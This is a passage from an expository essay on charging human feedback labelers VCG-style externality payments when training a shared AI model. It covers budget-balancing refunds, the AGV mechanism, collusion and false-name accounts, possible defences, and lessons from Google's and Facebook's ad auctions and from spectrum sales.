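For example, four people value a single item at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The winner pays 8. The minimum for each person is the second-highest value among the other three, which is 5 for the top two and 8 for the others. Each person is refunded a quarter of their minimum, so the refunds are 1.25, 1.25, 2 and 2. They total 6.5, or 81% of the payment. With more people, the share that the auctioneer can't return shrinks toward zero.

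This works much less well for a shared model. Cavallo proved that when people might have any valuations, no refund is possible without risking a deficit or making some people worse off for taking part. In the panel choosing between A and B, labeler 2 could have reported that A was worth 10 to her. No other labeler could then have changed the result, and the developer would have collected nothing, so labeler 2's refund must be zero. The same goes for the other two. If the developer somehow knew that labelers 2 and 3 could never prefer A, the rule would return 2/3 to each of them, which together is a third of the 4 collected.

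When opinions are pooled, all the money can be returned, because squared gaps restrict the possible valuations. The charges add up to the sample variance of the reports. If the developer refunds each labeler $1/N$ of the sample variance of the others' reports, the refunds add up to the same amount, provided there are at least three labelers. In the panel of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, labeler 1 pays 0.036 and gets no refund. The other two each pay 0.009 and receive 0.027, so her money goes to the people she pulled the result away from. Cavallo states that no rule that treats people alike can return more than his, but omits the proof for the general case. This panel is a counterexample, because his rule returns only half the money and the refund described here returns all of it.

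### Balancing the budget with expected costs

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism, often shortened to AGV, always balances the budget. Instead of using the others' actual reports to calculate labeler $i$'s externality, the developer uses her own beliefs about what they are likely to want. Let $G_i(r_i)$ be the average change that labeler $i$'s report makes to the others' total valuation under those beliefs. Labeler $i$ then receives

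$$G_i(r_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}G_k(r_k).$$

Each labeler $i$ receives $G_i$, the average benefit she brings the others, or pays if it is negative. The others fund $G_i$ in equal shares. Those shares add up to $G_i$, so all the payments sum to zero.

In Csóka's example, three people decide whether to make a change. Each is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6, and the change is worthwhile if at least two gain. A person who reports 10 raises the others' average total from 6 to 7, and one who reports −6 lowers it to 5, so $G_i$ is 1 or −1. Someone who would lose 6 averages −2.5 from the change and her own $G_i$ combined if she is honest. If she claims to gain 10, the change happens more often and she averages −3.5.

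Telling the truth is best for the labeler here only on average. Suppose she learns that the other two will both report −6. The change will fail whatever she says, but claiming to gain 10 earns her 2 more than telling the truth. The same lie also earns her more if both will report 10, because the change will go ahead whatever she says. The developer also needs accurate beliefs about what labelers want, but hired them partly to find that out.

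Cavallo points out that a labeler can also end up worse off for taking part. In Csóka's example, if two people report −6 and the third reports 10, nothing changes, yet the first two each pay the third 1.

### Labelers who plan together

In the earlier example of collusion, labelers 2 and 3 got B for free by each reporting 6 for it. They don't have to coordinate precisely:

| Value that labelers 2 and 3 each report for B | Winner | Each one's cost | Each one's net gain |
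|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (truth) | A | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 2 |

Each partner risks a loss if the other reports honestly. If labeler 2 reports 6 but labeler 3 is honest, B still wins, and labeler 2 pays 3 for an outcome worth 2 to her. But labeler 3 gains nothing by breaking the agreement, since she gets B for free either way.

Rothkopf describes the same stability of collusion in second-price auctions. A bidder who values an item at \$100 can bribe a rival who values it at \$90 to stay out, and still bid \$100. If the rival bids \$90 anyway, she loses the auction and forfeits the bribe. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the first bidder would have to bid low to benefit from the deal, and the rival could then outbid him.

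Labelers can still gain by colluding when their opinions are averaged. Suppose ten labelers in a panel of 100 hold the opinion 0.6, and the other 90 report 0.5. If all ten report 1 instead of 0.6, the pooled opinion rises from 0.51 to 0.55, and the sum of each one's loss and cost falls from 0.0082 to 0.0045. Any one of them would have been worse off exaggerating alone.

Refunds can make collusion more attractive. In the panel of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the two labelers who agree can gain at most 0.009 each by lying together if the developer keeps the money. With refunds that balance the budget, they gain 0.04 each by reporting 0, because labeler 1's cost rises to 0.08 and is refunded entirely to them.

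AGV is also vulnerable to collusion. In Csóka's example, one person would lose 6 from the change and another would gain 10. If both claim they would gain 10, their combined utility rises from 1 to 6 when the third person reports −6, and from 3 to 4 when the third person reports 10. In either case, they can split the gain.

### One person with two accounts

A labeler who can open a second account can collude without a partner. Suppose there are only two labelers, and labeler 1 values A at 5 while labeler 2 values B at 2. Labeler 2 would have to pay 5 to win with one account, but she wins and pays nothing if she opens two accounts that each report 6.

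Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara pointed out this weakness in 1999, and Rothkopf gives a version of it. One bidder values three items together at \$2 and another values them at \$3. The second bidder would ordinarily win and pay \$2. If he instead bids \$1 on each item, using a different name for each, he wins all three and pays nothing.

Groups can benefit from splitting up even if they report their preferences honestly. In the earlier example of two hospitals with two doctors each, Hospital 1 pays 0.120. If it registers each doctor as a separate group, the trained model is the same but the two payments total only 0.062. Sun and colleagues' payments deter a group from lying about its size, but here the hospital lies only about which doctors belong together. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a similar effect on mergers, in which two companies would each win a licence for nothing but would pay \$2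 billion in total if they merged first.

### Defences and what they cost

Identity checks are the most direct defence against false accounts. A company that employs its labelers already knows who they are, but an open online panel might have to give up anonymity, which people may want when they judge political answers. Checks also don't stop real people from colluding.

Capping reports limits the damage from collusion but doesn't prevent it. If nobody may report more than 4, labelers 2 and 3 can still get B without paying by both reporting 4, which labeler 1 can't outbid. The cap does stop two people from outweighing a thousand others, but it also suppresses honest strong preferences. With a cap of 3, B wins 4 to 3 when everyone reports as honestly as the cap allows, although A is worth more.

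Random assignment makes colluders unlikely to share a panel. If 100 people in a pool of 10,000 are colluding and the developer draws panels of three, a colluder has only about a 2% chance of sharing a panel with another. Otherwise, she bears the full cost of exaggerating. But the developer has to keep panels small, which averages out less noise, and can't choose the best-qualified people for each question.

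*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) suggests a similar precaution for peer prediction, picking at random whose report to compare with a labeler's. In its image-labelling example, looking at an image costs a labeler 0.1, and she earns 5/32 if the two reports agree and loses 5/32 if they don't. Honest labelers agree 82% of the time, so they earn 0.1 on average, which only covers the cost of looking. Two people who always give the same label earn 5/32 without looking whenever the mechanism compares them with each other. Since honest labelers make no profit, even a small chance of being compared makes colluding worthwhile, and the developer would have to pay more than the minimum to deter it.

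Another option is to make useful manipulations hard to find. Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, require only that finding one be NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. Some cases can still be easy, and two friends who both want style B could work out how to collude without a computer.

Csóka and colleagues designed the transferable-utility Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, which resists collusion directly. It processes reports one at a time. If a report raises another person's expected gain, that person pays the reporter the increase. If it lowers that gain, the reporter pays that person the decrease. In the example with three people, everyone expects to gain 3 at the start. If the first person reports −6, the others' expected gains fall to 2.5 each, so she pays each of them 0.5.

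Averaged over the two preferences she might have, an honest person gets 3 whatever the others do. The three people's total can't average more than 9, so no group can raise its expected total by lying while the others are honest. The payments also balance. However, the mechanism relies on the developer's beliefs about people's preferences and requires those preferences to be independent of one another. It also loses the main advantage of VCG, which is that honesty is a dominant strategy.

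### Which criticisms of auctions carry over

Ausubel and Milgrom's main objection, which they call decisive for most practical applications, is low revenue. In their example, one bidder offers \$2 billion for two licences together, and two others each offer \$2 billion for a single licence. The two others win and pay nothing. But a developer collecting feedback isn't trying to make money from the charges, so low revenue doesn't hurt her, and it leaves less to refund.

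Rothkopf's objections about effort apply only partly here. Labelers who report a single opinion don't have to value every combination of items, but calculating exact payments can still require extra training runs.

The collusion problem in auctions also arises with feedback, where it may be worse. Ausubel and Milgrom show that their examples of collusion by losing bidders and of bidding under false names no longer work if every bidder sees the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. Labelers who share one model don't have this protection, because when two of them favour the same style, each one's report lowers what the other has to pay.

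Privacy matters in both settings. Rothkopf gives the example of a builder who wins a contract with an honest bid of \$100 million when the next bid is \$150 million. Banks and unions then know the builder has \$50 million to spare and can bargain for some of it. Labelers may have more personal reasons to hide their honest reports if employers or governments could see how they judged political answers. Encryption could help, but Rothkopf knew of no practical general method for VCG.

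Rothkopf also warns about sequences of auctions. A company that needs a ton of sand by Wednesday can't decide what the sand is worth in Monday's auction without guessing Tuesday's price. Model training often has several rounds, and a report in one round can affect which answers labelers see in the next, so a labeler might accept a loss now to get better options later. The theorem covers this only if the developer treats the whole sequence as a single choice, which would require labelers to report on answers that don't exist yet.

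Finally, truth is only weakly dominant, so people who expect to lose have no reason to bid honestly. In one of Rothkopf's examples, a bidder who skips auctions she is sure to lose gives up nothing, but the seller's average revenue falls from 4.58 to 3.33. With feedback, the same behavior can lead to a wrong decision. If labelers 2 and 3 assume A will win and leave the form blank, A wins even if it is worth only 3 to labeler 1. Averaging mostly avoids this, because every report moves the result a little.

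### Externality charges in use

No developer is known to have charged labelers for the harm their reports cause others. Landolt and colleagues' electricity payments exist only in simulation. The best evidence from practice comes from online advertising.

Rothkopf wrote in 2007 that he knew of nobody who had run a general VCG process in real commerce. Varian and Harris, who both worked at Google, reported in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (2014) that Facebook used VCG to sell advertisements and that Google had launched a version in late 2012.

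Suppose a page has two advertising slots, which get 100 and 60 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 5, 4 and 3. The first advertiser gets the top slot. Without it, the second would move up and gain 40 clicks worth 4 each, and the third would gain 60 clicks worth 3 each, so the first pays 340. Google can charge this amount without predicting the clicks, by charging the first advertiser 4 for every click on the top slot and giving back 1 for every click on the second slot.

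Google had considered VCG in 2002 and shelved it. Its existing auction was growing fast and took up the engineers' time, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids above their usual levels. Ten years later, Google wanted to vary the layout of its ads, such as by enlarging one relevant ad and dropping the others. VCG made it easy to decide when to do this and what to charge. Honest bids also allowed the same ads to compete in other auctions where honesty was the best strategy.

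The final system was not pure VCG, and Varian and Harris describe many special cases that complicated the design. They say it seems to be working well but give no figures. They also say most published criticisms don't apply to their situation.

Governments have had more trouble. Rothkopf recounts that when New Zealand sold radio spectrum in second-price auctions, one company bid NZ\$100,000 and paid NZ\$6, and another bid NZ\$7 million and paid NZ\$5,000. Ausubel and Milgrom note that public anger at such gaps can lead governments to cancel or renegotiate sales. In *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, Levin and Skrzypacz (2014) studied the combinatorial clock auction, a later design that many governments adopted for large spectrum sales. They found that it allows equilibria in which bidders ask for more or less than they want, or prey on rivals.

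Advertisers are much easier to charge than labelers because they expect to pay, can express what they want as a price per click, and bid often enough to learn how the auction works. Labelers expect a wage and may never have thought about how much money a change in a chatbot's tone is worth to them.
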